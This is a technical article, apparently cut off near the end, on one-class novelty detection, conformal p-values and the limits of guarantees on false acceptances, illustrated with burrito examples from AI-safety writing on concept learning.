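# One-sided error guarantees for novelty detectors trained only on positive examples

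## The two errors of a detector trained only on normal examples

Novelty detection is the task of spotting instances that differ from a set of ordinary examples. Banks use it to catch suspicious card payments, and engineers use it to notice that a machine has begun to fail. It is also called anomaly detection, outlier detection or one-class classification, names that reflect its different uses more than any deep difference in method. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) describes the central idea as learning a model of normality from normal data and treating departures from it as anomalies.

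An ordinary classifier learns from examples of every class it must tell apart, whereas a novelty detector has examples of only one class and must decide whether a new instance belongs to it. Khan and Madden (2013), in their survey *One-Class Classification*, describe a classifier trained only on fruits and vegetables, which will label a cat as one or the other because it has no other label. Often nobody has examples from outside the class a novelty detector is trained on. Measurements of a healthy machine are easy to collect, but most of its possible faults have never happened, and waiting for them could be expensive or dangerous.

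### Burritos, scores and thresholds

Suppose a machine receives detailed scans of burritos that people ate and found good, and must accept a new burrito only if it is of that kind. In writing on AI safety, Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* uses a version of this example with both burritos and non-burritos, and *Learning a concept using only positive examples* drops the non-burritos. A system that makes burritos needs a goal concept, the set of outcomes it is supposed to bring about. If it learns this concept by separating good burritos from bad ones, a bad example laced with botulinum toxin may not stop it from using ricin. A concept drawn closely around the good examples might exclude both poisons without anyone having to list them, though this is open to debate.

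A burrito from the same source as the good examples is a *normal instance*. A burrito from any other source, or one that falls outside the concept, is a *strange instance*. Both terms refer to a burrito's origin, not its appearance. Ruff and colleagues make a similar distinction with cats. If cats are the normal class, a dog comes from a different source, while a LaPerm, a rare breed, is an unusual cat but still a cat. They call both anomalies because the same methods look for both. When counting errors, though, the origin matters. Rejecting the kitchen's once-a-year burrito with pineapple is an error on a normal instance, and accepting a poisoned burrito that looks like all the others is an error on a strange one.

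The detector consists of a *strangeness score* and a *threshold*. The score s(x) is a number that is higher the less an instance x resembles the examples. It might be the distance between a burrito's chemical composition and that of the nearest example. If the detector contains a statistical model of the examples, the score might be the negative logarithm of the probability density that the model assigns to x. The detector accepts x if s(x) is at most the threshold t, and otherwise rejects it. Some papers use the opposite convention, including *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2022), where a low score indicates an outlier. Unlike a yes-or-no answer alone, a score ranks all instances and lets the designer move the threshold later without retraining. A common way to choose t is to look at the scores of normal examples kept out of training, called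 *calibration examples*.

For example, a detector might judge burritos only by weight. If the weights of normal burritos follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 300 grams and a standard deviation of 20 grams, the detector can score each burrito by how far its weight is from 300 grams. About 95% of a Gaussian lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean, so a threshold of 39.2 grams accepts burritos between roughly 261 and 339 grams and rejects about 5% of the normal ones.

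All of this assumes that the training examples really are normal, as Bates and colleagues do. Ruff and colleagues consider clean data rather rare in practice, since a few undetected anomalies may be in the training set and distort the boundary. An example of such an anomaly is a burrito that someone praised at lunch but regretted eating later that night.

### Two errors, and two meanings of "false positive"

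The 5% of normal burritos that the weight detector rejects are *false rejections*. The false rejection rate is the share of normal instances that a detector rejects, and α is the limit that the designer sets on it. The *false acceptance rate*, written β, is the share of strange instances that the detector accepts.

Both rates depend on a distribution, which is the rule that gives each possible outcome its probability. One can think of it as the long-run shares in which a source turns out its different products. If P is the distribution of normal instances, Q that of strange ones, and X a random instance, then:

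- false rejection rate = P(s(X) > t)
- false acceptance rate β = Q(s(X) ≤ t)

For a given detector, the false rejection rate depends only on P and the false acceptance rate only on Q. *On the Foundations of Adversarial Single-Class Classification* (El-Yaniv and Nisenson, 2010) treats the problem as a game in which the learner has a sample from P and an adversary chooses Q. A detector is valid if its false rejection rate stays within the limit. A valid detector is optimal if it guarantees the smallest false acceptance rate.

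Authors give these errors conflicting names because they disagree about which class is "positive". In anomaly detection, a positive result is usually an alarm, as with a medical test. *Representation Learning for Content-Sensitive Anomaly Detection in Industrial Networks* (2022) labels normal data "negatives" and abnormal data "positives", so a false positive is an alarm raised on normal data. In concept learning, a positive is a member of the concept, and a false positive is a non-member accepted as a member. Khan and Madden use "positive" in this second sense, as does the discussion beneath Arbital's article.

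| Work | Rejecting a normal instance | Accepting a strange instance |
|---|---|---|
| El-Yaniv and Nisenson | false positive, type I error | false negative, type II error |
| Ruff and colleagues | false alarm, type I error | miss, type II error |
| Khan and Madden | false negative | false positive |
| Arbital | false negative | false positive |

A guarantee of "few false positives" can mean either that the machine seldom rejects a good burrito or that it seldom accepts a bad one. Papers also use symbols inconsistently. El-Yaniv and Nisenson write δ for the limit that Ruff and colleagues call α, while Bates and colleagues use δ for the probability that a guarantee fails.

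### What links the examples to later burritos

A limit on false rejections applies to burritos the detector has not yet processed, so these must be related in some way to the training examples. The usual assumption is that all the burritos, in training and afterward, are independent draws from one distribution. This means that they all come from the same source and that, for anyone who already knows the distribution, seeing some of them doesn't help predict the rest.

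A slightly weaker assumption is often enough. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines a sequence as *exchangeable* if its joint distribution stays the same under every reordering. Informally, the sequence is equally likely to appear in any order. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, but other sequences can be too.

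An inspector draws burritos at random, without replacement, from a box of 100, 3 of which are very spicy. The draws are not independent, because drawing a spicy burrito first lowers the chance that the next is spicy from 3/100 to 2/99. But "spicy, then mild" and "mild, then spicy" are equally likely, with probabilities 3/100 × 97/99 and 97/100 × 3/99. *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Conformal Prediction Sets* (2020) gives the same example with two cases, A and B, drawn from a population of N, where either order has probability 1/N × 1/(N−1).

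A thought experiment in Stuart Armstrong's *The radioactive burrito and learning from positive examples* (2017) gives an example of a sequence that is not exchangeable. A distant gamma ray burst raises the level of carbon-14 throughout the food chain. All the example burritos date from this period, but the radiation has faded by the time the machine has to make its own. Suppose there are 20 radioactive examples followed by one ordinary burrito. If the sequence were exchangeable, the ordinary burrito would be equally likely to appear in any of the 21 positions, but here it always comes last. A detector that relied on the radiation to recognise burritos would reject every new one, however good, so its false rejection rate would be 100% whatever α the designer had chosen.

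Armstrong rightly calls the example contrived, but the same failure occurs in ordinary settings, as when suppliers change or recipes drift. *Conformal time series decomposition with component-wise exchangeability* (2024) lists data with dependence over time among the settings that violate exchangeability. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) describe exchangeability as only slightly weaker than assuming independent draws from one distribution, which they regard as far too strong for general use. Where exchangeability does hold, a new normal burrito's score is equally likely to fall at any rank among the calibration scores (ties aside), and conformal p-values use this to limit false rejections.

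### A guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ

The designer's examples are random, and so is each new burrito. An unlucky set of examples can produce a badly placed threshold, which the detector then applies to every burrito that follows.

Bates and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of guarantee. The weaker kind holds on average over both sources of chance. Imagine 100 kitchens, each with its own examples and its own detector, all aiming at α = 5%. If 60 of the detectors reject 2% of normal burritos and the other 40 reject 9%, the average is 4.8%, which is within the limit even though 40 detectors are well over it.

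The stronger kind has the form "with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the examples, the false rejection rate is at most α". Here δ limits how often the procedure produces a detector that wrongly rejects more than a fraction α of normal instances. With δ = 0.1, each kitchen has at least a 90% chance of getting a detector that stays within that limit. Lowering δ while keeping α and the calibration examples the same generally requires a higher threshold, so the detector rejects fewer burritos, including strange ones. In experiments by Bates and colleagues, stronger guarantees sometimes reduced a detector's power to catch outliers.

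Neither kind of guarantee establishes whether the detector in a particular kitchen has a false rejection rate within α. Shafer and Vovk (2007), in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, stress that a confidence level is a full probability only before the data are observed. After that, a given detector's false rejection rate is fixed and is either within α or not. The 90% confidence applies to the method that produced the detector.

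### Counting each error

Suppose a tester has 1,000 fresh normal burritos and 1,000 strange ones. A detector that accepts everything makes no false rejections and 1,000 false acceptances, and one that rejects everything does the reverse. Either error is therefore easy to eliminate if the other does not matter. Ruff and colleagues make the same point geometrically. A large enough ball around the data encloses every normal point and so causes no false rejections, but it is hard to avoid drawing the boundary too loosely.

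Even a strict-looking limit on false rejections is easy to meet on its own. A detector that rejects one in twenty burritos at random has a false rejection rate of 5%, but it also accepts about 950 of the 1,000 strange burritos.

With a real score, raising the threshold never increases the false rejection rate or decreases β. How much β changes depends on the scores of the strange instances. Combining the two errors into one accuracy figure hides this. In a batch of 990 normal burritos and 10 poisoned ones, the detector that accepts everything is 99% accurate even though β is 100%. Khan and Madden warn that accuracy can mislead in this way when the test contains too few outliers.

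A tester with only normal examples would not have the 1,000 strange burritos. They could still run the normal ones through the detector, find that it rejects 50, and estimate the false rejection rate at 5%, but they could not estimate β because they would have no strange burritos to count. Khan and Madden explain this with a table that has one column for each class. The shares accepted and rejected in each column add up to one, so a single count fills in the whole column for normal instances but leaves the column for strange instances empty.

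Two detectors can also perform equally well on the normal burritos and differ on everything else. Suppose one judges by weight and the other by chemical composition, and each rejects 50 of the 1,000. If someone then adds a lethal trace of botulinum toxin to burritos from the same kitchen, their weights hardly change, and the weight detector accepts about 95% of them. The chemical detector might catch every one. Limiting β as well therefore requires assumptions or data beyond the normal examples. The remaining questions are which ones are needed, what their drawbacks are, and whether the limit still holds when a search rather than chance picks the instances.

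## How the rate of rejecting normal instances is bounded

If a detector is trained only on normal burritos, running more normal burritos through it gives an estimate of its false rejection rate. To get a proven limit on that rate, a designer can set the threshold by conformal prediction, a family of methods that Vladimir Vovk and others built on the assumption that the examples are exchangeable. The limit holds for any strangeness score, such as a kitchen scale reading or the output of a neural network, and the designer doesn't need to know how normal burritos are distributed.

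### Split conformal detection, step by step

The simplest version is *split conformal* detection. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, use the same score direction as here, and their procedure runs as follows:

1. Divide the normal examples at random into a training set and n calibration examples.
2. Train the strangeness score s on the training set alone, and then leave it unchanged.
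3. Score the n calibration examples.
4. For a new instance x, compute p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as s(x)) / (n + 1).
5. Reject x if p(x) ≤ α.

The number p(x) is the *conformal p-value* of x. If 11 of 999 calibration burritos score at least as high as a new one, its p-value is 12/1,000, or 0.012, and a detector with α = 0.05 rejects it.

To see why this limits false rejections, suppose that x is a normal burrito, exchangeable with the calibration examples. The score was already fixed when they arrived, so the n + 1 scores are exchangeable too. If no two are equal, the new score is equally likely to be the highest, the second highest, and so on down to the lowest. Each rank has probability 1/(n + 1). If the new score is the r-th highest, r − 1 calibration scores lie above it and p(x) = r/(n + 1). The detector rejects x when r is at most α(n + 1), so

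P(p(x) ≤ α) = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋ / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. Rounding costs less than 1/(n + 1), so the false rejection rate also stays close to α from below when n is large. Equal scores can only raise p-values and make rejections rarer. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, suggest breaking ties with a little random noise. Nothing in the proof requires the score to be any good, which is one reason why it gives no limit on false acceptances.

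With n = 999 and α = 0.05, there are 1,000 possible ranks, and the detector rejects any burrito that ranks in the top 50. A normal burrito ranks that high with probability exactly 5%. Equivalently, the threshold t is the 50th-highest calibration score, and the detector rejects any burrito that scores above it.

With few calibration examples, the detector may be unable to reject anything. The lowest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration examples, and a test instance gets it by scoring higher than all of them. Rejecting at α = 0.05 therefore requires at least 19 calibration examples, and rejecting at α = 0.01 requires at least 99. With 18 examples, the lowest p-value is 1/19, or about 0.053, so at α = 0.05 the detector meets its limit on false rejections only because it accepts every instance, normal or novel.

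The bound would fail without the 1 in the numerator. With nine calibration examples, a new normal instance outscores all of them one time in ten. If the p-value were the share of calibration scores at least as high as the new score, it would be 0 in that case, and the detector would reject the instance at every α.

Keeping the calibration examples out of training matters just as much. Suppose the score is the distance to the nearest training example and the designer calibrates on the training examples themselves. Each is at distance zero from itself, so every new example scores higher than all of them and the detector rejects it. Hennhöfer and colleagues warn of a related problem in PyOD, a library of anomaly detectors. The guarantee fails for some of its methods, including COPOD, ECOD and LOCI, because they don't apply a fixed scoring function after training.

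### What the average over calibration sets hides

The limit just proved holds on average over calibration sets, which statisticians call *marginal validity*. It is the weaker kind of guarantee from the example of the 100 kitchens. For conformal p-values, we can calculate exactly how much the kitchens differ.

Each calibration example has some share of all normal burritos that would score higher than it. If scores vary continuously, this share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, because an example is as likely to be in the strangest tenth of normal burritos as in any other tenth. The threshold is the 50th-highest calibration score, so the detector's actual false rejection rate is the 50th-smallest of 999 such shares. This rate follows a Beta(50, 950) distribution, with a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. Bates and colleagues give the general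 form, Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ), where ℓ is α(n + 1) rounded down.

About 95% of kitchens with 999 calibration examples would therefore get a detector that rejects between 3.7% and 6.4% of normal burritos, and about 48% would get one that rejects more than the 5% they asked for. With the minimum of 19 examples, the average rejection rate is still 5%, but about one kitchen in seven would reject more than 10% of its normal burritos.

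The relative spread shrinks roughly as 1/√(nα), so a lower α requires more examples. Bates and colleagues illustrate this with 1,600 calibration examples. At α = 10% the true rate is very unlikely to exceed 12%, but at α = 1% it could easily exceed 1.5%.

### Guarantees for a single calibration set

A kitchen with only one calibration set may want better than even odds that its true error rate is below the target. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, solve this problem for classifiers where one error matters more than the other, such as mistaking a cancer patient for a healthy one. They first tried the obvious approach on 1,000 simulated data sets, choosing the lowest threshold that at most 5% of the examples from the protected class exceeded. Only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true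 error rate below 5%, and cross-validation did no better.

Their remedy is a higher threshold, and it carries over to novelty detection because setting it takes examples from the protected class alone. Let the threshold be the k-th lowest of the n calibration scores, and let c be the score that a share α of normal burritos exceed. The false rejection rate is above α only if the threshold lies below c, which means that at least k calibration scores lie below c. If the examples are independent, each falls below c with probability 1 − α, so the chance of a bad threshold is

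v(k) = Σ (from j = k to n) C(n, j) (1 − α)^j α^(n−j),

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j examples out of n. The designer picks the smallest k for which v(k) is at most δ.

For n = 999 and α = δ = 0.05, the calculation gives k = 961, so the threshold is the 961st-lowest score instead of the 950th, which is the ordinary conformal threshold. This lowers the average rejection rate for normal burritos from 5% to 3.9%, and the chance that the detector's true rate exceeds 5% falls from 48% to below 5%. The drawback is that the detector now accepts any strange burrito that scores between the two thresholds.

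The minimum number of examples comes from the strictest choice, k = n, where the threshold is the highest calibration score. The formula then reduces to v(n) = (1 − α)^n, the chance that all n scores lie below c. Requiring this to be at most δ gives

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

At α = δ = 0.05 the right-hand side is 58.4, so the kitchen needs 59 calibration examples, about three times as many as for the marginal guarantee. If it accepts δ = 0.1, it needs 45. If it instead keeps δ at 0.05 and accepts α = 0.1, it needs 29. (Tong and colleagues print these last two figures the wrong way round.)

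Some data sets have fewer than the minimum of 59 examples. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2020), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, describe a lung cancer data set with only 31 patients in the rarer class. They avoid the minimum by assuming that both classes follow Gaussian distributions with the same covariance, which lets them calculate a threshold instead of choosing one from the ranked scores. The guarantee then depends on that assumption.

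The order-statistic method requires the designer to choose α first. Bates and colleagues remove this requirement by constructing *calibration-conditional* p-values. With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration set, the share of normal instances with a p-value of at most α is at most α, simultaneously for every α.

Bates and colleagues use the same evenly spread numbers. If the ordinary p-value of x is i/(n + 1), then x scores above the i-th-highest calibration score. The true share of normal burritos above that calibration score is the i-th-smallest of the n random numbers. They find limits b₁ ≤ b₂ ≤ … ≤ bₙ such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the smallest number is at most b₁, the second smallest is at most b₂, and so on for all n. They then replace the p-value i/(n + 1) with bᵢ.

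The limits need to be tight mainly for small p-values, because only those lead to rejections. Bates and colleagues therefore use a generalized form of Simes' inequality, which keeps the limits tight there. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, this adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to 0.038 and the lowest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046. The cruder Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality adds about 0.039 to every p-value, so a detector using it could never reject anything at α = 0.03.

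### Testing many instances at once

A low false rejection rate can still mean many false alarms. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) uses α = 0.001 for a detector that takes a reading every 10 seconds, so a healthy system causes a false alarm about once every three hours.

Fisher's combination test is a standard way to check whether a whole batch is normal. It combines m p-values into the statistic T = −2 Σ log pᵢ, which is large when the p-values are low. If the p-values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, T follows a chi-square distribution with 2m degrees of freedom, so the tester can look up which values of T are implausibly large for a normal batch.

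Conformal p-values are not independent, because they all come from the same n calibration examples. If those examples happen to be unusually plain burritos, all new burritos will tend to get lower p-values, and Fisher's test will wrongly treat these as m independent pieces of evidence. The correlation between any two p-values of normal instances is only 1/(n + 2), but a batch contains many pairs. Bates and colleagues prove that, in large samples, the variance of Fisher's statistic T is 1 + m/n times what it would be if the p-values were independent.

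When there are three times as many test examples (m) as calibration examples (n), a test meant to reject 5% of normal batches rejects 20.5% of them. For the worst 10% of calibration sets, it rejects at least 71.7%. As m/n grows, the average error rate approaches 50%. Bates and colleagues correct the test by dividing the distance between the test statistic T and its mean, 2m, by √(1 + m/n).

More often the tester wants to know which burritos in a batch to throw out. Suppose 10 of 1,000 are strange and the detector has α = 5%. It flags about 50 of the 990 normal ones, so even if it catches all 10 strange ones, about 83% of the flagged burritos are normal. The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of normal instances among those flagged, counted as zero if the detector flags nothing.

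The usual way to limit this rate to a target q is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the m p-values from lowest to highest, finds the largest k for which the k-th lowest is at most kq/m, and flags those k instances. Bashari, Epstein and colleagues (2023), in *Derandomized novelty detection with FDR control via conformal e-values*, give an intuitive account of why this works. For any threshold t, the calibration examples provide an estimate of the share of false discoveries:

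m/(n + 1) × (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ t) / (number of test scores ≥ t).

Suppose there are 999 calibration burritos and 1,000 new ones, and 3 calibration scores and 40 new scores reach some threshold. About 4 of those 40 new burritos are then probably normal, so the estimated share of normal burritos among them is 10%. The procedure uses the lowest threshold at which this estimate is at most q.

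Sharing a calibration set invalidates Fisher's test but not the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Bates and colleagues prove that conformal p-values have a form of positive dependence, roughly meaning that they tend to rise and fall together, and the procedure is known to work under this form of dependence. It keeps the false discovery rate at or below (1 − π)q, where π is the share of strange instances in the batch.

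Like the false rejection rate, the false discovery rate counts only errors on normal instances. If a batch contains 500 poisoned burritos and the detector flags 10 of them and nothing else, it makes no false discoveries, even though it misses the other 490. A detector that flags nothing also has a false discovery rate of zero.

The procedure can also miss a single strange instance, whatever its score. With n = 999, m = 1,000 and q = 10%, the lowest possible p-value is 0.001, and the cutoff kq/m reaches 0.001 only at k = 10. The procedure flags either at least ten burritos or none, so it never flags a single poisoned burrito among 999 unremarkable ones. More calibration examples solve this. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) points out that finding individual outliers requires a calibration set that is large relative to the batch, whereas testing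 whether a batch contains too many outliers becomes easier as the batch grows. In one of its simulations, such a test succeeded almost every time with about 20 calibration examples.

The false discovery rate is again an average, so the share of false discoveries in a single batch can be much higher, as Song, Jin and Candès (2026) note in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*. They also warn that a tester who sees few discoveries at q = 5% and then switches to 10% loses the guarantee. Under exchangeability, the joint distribution of normal p-values is the same for every score and every data source, so they simulate this distribution to derive an upper limit on the actual share of false discoveries. With probability at least 1 − δ, the limit holds at all thresholds at once, so the tester can choose a threshold after looking at the data.

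Hennhöfer and colleagues' Python package, nonconform, implements much of this by adding conformal p-values to existing anomaly detectors. By default it gives the marginal guarantee and applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, but users can choose calibration-conditional p-values instead. In a demonstration on Shuttle, a common benchmark data set, with 1,000 calibration examples and a target false discovery rate of 20%, 18% of the flagged instances were normal, as the theory predicts, and the detector caught 99% of the strange ones. The 99% depends on the score and the strange instances used, and the package could calculate it only because the data set labels those instances.

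### Drift and dependence

All these guarantees rely on exchangeability, which data collected over time often violate. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) distinguishes distribution changes from dependence between successive observations, such as when a warm refrigerator affects a whole afternoon's burritos. Instances that an optimizer selects are generally not exchangeable with the calibration examples either.

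A bound still exists, but it gets looser. Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring*, apply a theorem of Barber and colleagues from 2023. Give each past score a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, and let W be the sum of the weights. Then

false rejection rate ≤ α + Σ wᵢdᵢ / (W + 1).

Here dᵢ is the total variation distance between the joint distribution of the scores and the joint distribution after the new score and the i-th past score are swapped. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event. Under exchangeability every dᵢ is zero, so the bound equals the earlier limit. If every dᵢ is 0.02, a detector set to 5% may reject up to about 7% of normal instances.

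The formula suggests giving more weight to past scores that resemble current ones. The distances are usually unknown, so the designer can't calculate the limit. Martinez Gil and colleagues instead learn the weights as data arrive, choosing weights that make recent p-values as evenly spread as possible.

Discarding or down-weighting old data also limits how small a p-value can be. If each past score counts 1% less than the one after it, the weights never add up to more than 100, so no p-value can fall below about 1/101, however long the record is.

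The designer can make a more exact repair when the mix of normal instances changes but the meaning of "normal" does not. Suppose large burritos made up a tenth of the calibration examples and now make up half of the orders. The designer can weight each calibration example by how much more common its kind has become, so that large burritos count for more. With the correct weights, the conformal p-value of a single new burrito is valid again. In practice, the designer has to estimate the weights, often by training a classifier to tell calibration examples from new instances, so the guarantee depends on how accurate the estimates are.

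Weighting cannot help if the calibration set has no examples of the new kind. In Armstrong's thought experiment, every example burrito is radioactive and none of the new ones are, so there are no non-radioactive examples to give more weight to.

*Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026) shows that weighting can raise the smallest possible p-value when data are scarce. A new instance with weight w cannot get a p-value below w/(W + w), where W is the total weight of the calibration examples. If 10 of 999 calibration burritos have a weight of 100 and the others have a weight of 1, a new burrito with a weight of 100 cannot get a p-value below 4.8%, compared with 0.1% without weights. The effective size of the calibration set falls from 999 examples to about 39.

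Randomizing the p-value removes this floor, but the detector may then miss a strange burrito because of an unlucky draw. Hennhöfer and Preisach instead smooth the distribution of calibration scores. Their method made detections in cases where the standard weighted method had made none, but its guarantee holds only as the number of examples grows without limit.

Weights also weaken the control of false discoveries. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure had kept the false discovery rate within its target in published experiments with weighted p-values, but it was not known whether it always would. Lim (2026) proved in *Almost Controlled* that it doesn't always. In one counterexample, about selecting promising candidates rather than finding outliers, the rate is 11.4% at a target of 10%, but this requires one weight to be 137 times another with only 80 calibration points. In another, where every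 tested instance is normal, the rate is 80.02% at a target of 80%.

These excesses are small and occur in contrived cases. Lim also proves an upper bound on the excess and derives a lowered target that restores control. Another option is weighted conformalized selection, a procedure by Jin and Candès with an exact guarantee when the weights are correct. The nonconform package switches to it whenever the user asks for weights.

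A kitchen can also watch for drift and recalibrate when it appears. The package includes *conformal martingales*, which work like a gambler betting that p-values will be too low. One version starts with 1 unit of money and multiplies it by 0.5/√p after each p-value p. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the money by 5, while one of 0.64 reduces it by more than a third. If the p-values are independent and evenly spread, the bets are fair and the chance that the money ever reaches 100 units is at most 1%, so reaching that level is strong evidence that something has changed. P-values computed from one fixed calibration set are not quite independent, so in that case the 1% is only a guide.

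### Strange instances among the calibration examples

The last assumption is that every calibration example is normal. If a few are poisoned burritos, the limit on false rejections usually still holds, but the detector becomes too lenient. When the poisoned burritos score high, as they should, they raise the threshold, and the detector rejects fewer burritos, both safe and poisoned.

Suppose 30 of 999 calibration burritos are poisoned, and poisoned burritos always outscore normal ones. At α = 1%, the threshold is the tenth-highest calibration score, which belongs to a poisoned burrito, so the detector never rejects a normal one. But it rejects a new poisoned burrito only if that burrito ranks among the top 10 of the 31 poisoned ones, so it misses about two in three. With a clean calibration set, the detector would reject every poisoned burrito.

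Bashari and colleagues turn this into a formula. With n₀ normal and n₁ strange calibration examples,

false rejection rate ≤ α − (n₁/(n₀ + 1)) × (1 − α − F),

where F is the expected share of the strange examples that score at or below the threshold. The original limit survives as long as F is at most 1 − α. It can fail if the strange examples score lower than normal ones, since they then dilute the calibration set and pull the threshold down. Even then the damage is limited. In the worst case F is 1, and 50 strange examples among 999 raise the limit from 5% to about 5.3%.

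*Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) adds that the limit can also fail if the score is trained on data containing anomalies, which it may then learn to treat as normal. However, when Bashari and colleagues contaminated the training and calibration sets at the same rate, the detectors still rejected fewer normal instances on average than the limit allows.

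The obvious remedy, deleting the highest-scoring calibration examples, breaks the limit on how often the detector rejects normal instances. If a designer removes the top 5% of a clean set and then sets α to 5%, the detector rejects nearly 10% of normal burritos. *When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?* (2026) shows that filtering clean data is harmless when the choice of which examples to keep doesn't depend on their scores, but here it does.

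Bashari and colleagues propose that a person inspect the 50 or so highest-scoring calibration examples and remove only the ones that really are strange. They compared the options on six image data sets with 5% contamination and a target of α = 1%:

| Calibration set | False rejection rate | Share of strange images caught, relative to no cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Contaminated, no cleaning | 0.4% | 1.0 |
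| Highest-scoring 5% deleted | 3.6% | 4.2 |
| 50 highest-scoring examples inspected | 0.8% | 1.8 |
| All strange examples removed (not feasible in practice) | 0.9% | 2.0 |

Deleting examples without inspecting them catches the largest number of strange images, but only because it rejects far more images of every kind. Inspecting them first gives results close to those of a perfectly clean set. Inspecting the same number of randomly chosen examples, 50, and calibrating only on the normal ones caught no strange images, because α = 1% requires at least 99 calibration examples.

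## Why normal examples alone cannot bound the acceptance of strange instances

The conformal limit on false rejections holds for any strangeness score, so a detector can meet it with any false acceptance rate β. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives random noise as an example of a score that keeps the guarantee but makes the result useless. With α = 0.05, a detector using that score accepts about 95% of all inputs, poisoned or not.

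A score can also be worse than random. Take the weight detector again (mean 300 grams, standard deviation 20 grams), and suppose that all the strange burritos weigh 500 grams. Three different scores then meet the same limit:

| Strangeness score | Normal burritos rejected | 500-gram burritos accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from 300 grams | 5% | 0% |
| Random number | 5% | 95% |
| Minus the distance from 300 grams | 5% | 100% |

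The last score ranks the most ordinary burritos as the strangest, so the detector rejects only those within about 1.25 grams of the mean. All three detectors have the same guarantee, so the guarantee implies nothing about β.

Real models can also score strange instances as less strange than normal ones. In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) trained a neural network to estimate the probability of images of clothing, and treated low probability as a sign of strangeness. A random image of a handwritten digit got a higher strangeness score than a random image of clothing only about 10% of the time.

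### The best detector depends on what it has to catch

A designer cannot avoid bad scores by working out the best detector from the normal distribution P alone, because which detector is best also depends on the strange distribution Q. Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, call errors of the first kind, here false rejections, very easy to control. The designer only has to make the rejection region small enough. But many regions have the same probability under P, and therefore the same rate of false rejections, while differing in how many strange instances they catch.

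Suppose that normal instances have probability density p and strange ones have density q. The Neyman–Pearson lemma states that, among all detectors with false rejection rate α, the one with the lowest β rejects x whenever

q(x) / p(x) ≥ c,

where the designer chooses the constant c to make the false rejection rate equal to α. This *likelihood ratio* measures how much more common an instance is among strange instances than among normal ones.

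The proof of the lemma compares this rejection region, W, with any other region V that has the same probability under P. Both detectors reject the instances in the overlap, so they differ only on the rest of W and the rest of V, which also have equal probability under P. In the rest of W, q is at least c times p, while in the rest of V, which lies outside W, q is less than c times p. The rest of W therefore has at least as much probability under Q as the rest of V, so W catches at least as many strange instances as V.

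The designer needs q to use this rule, and the best detector depends heavily on q. If strange burritos have a mean weight of 340 grams and the same spread as normal ones, the likelihood ratio rises with weight, so the best detector rejects everything above 332.9 grams. It catches 64% of the strange burritos. A detector that rejects both very light and very heavy burritos catches 52%, and one that rejects only the lightest 5% catches about one in 7,500. If the strange burritos instead have a mean of 260 grams, the detector that rejects only the lightest 5% is best. Neyman and Pearson find that, in the general version of this example, no single rejection region is best when the mean could be either higher or lower.

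They also consider a change in spread. Suppose a forger's machine makes burritos whose weights have a mean of 300 grams and a standard deviation of only 1 gram. The likelihood ratio is then highest at 300 grams, so the best detector uses the upside-down score, which was the worst of the three for 500-gram burritos. This detector catches 79% of the forgeries, while the ordinary weight detector catches practically none.

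Suppose normal instances fall evenly on the interval from 0 to 1 and α is 5%, so the detector can reject a region with a total length of at most 0.05. One possible strange source produces instances evenly across the lowest twentieth of the interval, and another does so across the highest twentieth. Rejecting the lowest twentieth catches everything from the first source and nothing from the second. Rejecting half of each twentieth catches half of the instances from each source. Whatever region the detector rejects, the two values of β add up to at least 100%.

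Now suppose there are twenty possible sources, one for each twentieth of the interval. The detector's catch rates for these sources add up to at most 100%, so β averages at least 95% across them. Rejecting one instance in twenty at random also gives a β of 95%.

Measuring more features also spreads the allowed false alarms across more of them. *No Free Lunch* (2023) argues that adding more and more features makes a detector worse at catching anomalies in each one. Suppose a detector measures several independent Gaussian features and rejects the 5% of burritos farthest from the average. If it measures one feature, it catches about 98% of burritos that are four standard deviations off in that feature. If it measures 100 features and the burritos are off by that much in only one, it catches about 29%.

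### A game against an unrestricted opponent

The twenty sources were only a few of the possibilities. El-Yaniv and Nisenson consider all of them in a version of their game where the opponent can choose any Q. They also assume that the designer knows P exactly, as if the designer had seen infinitely many normal examples.

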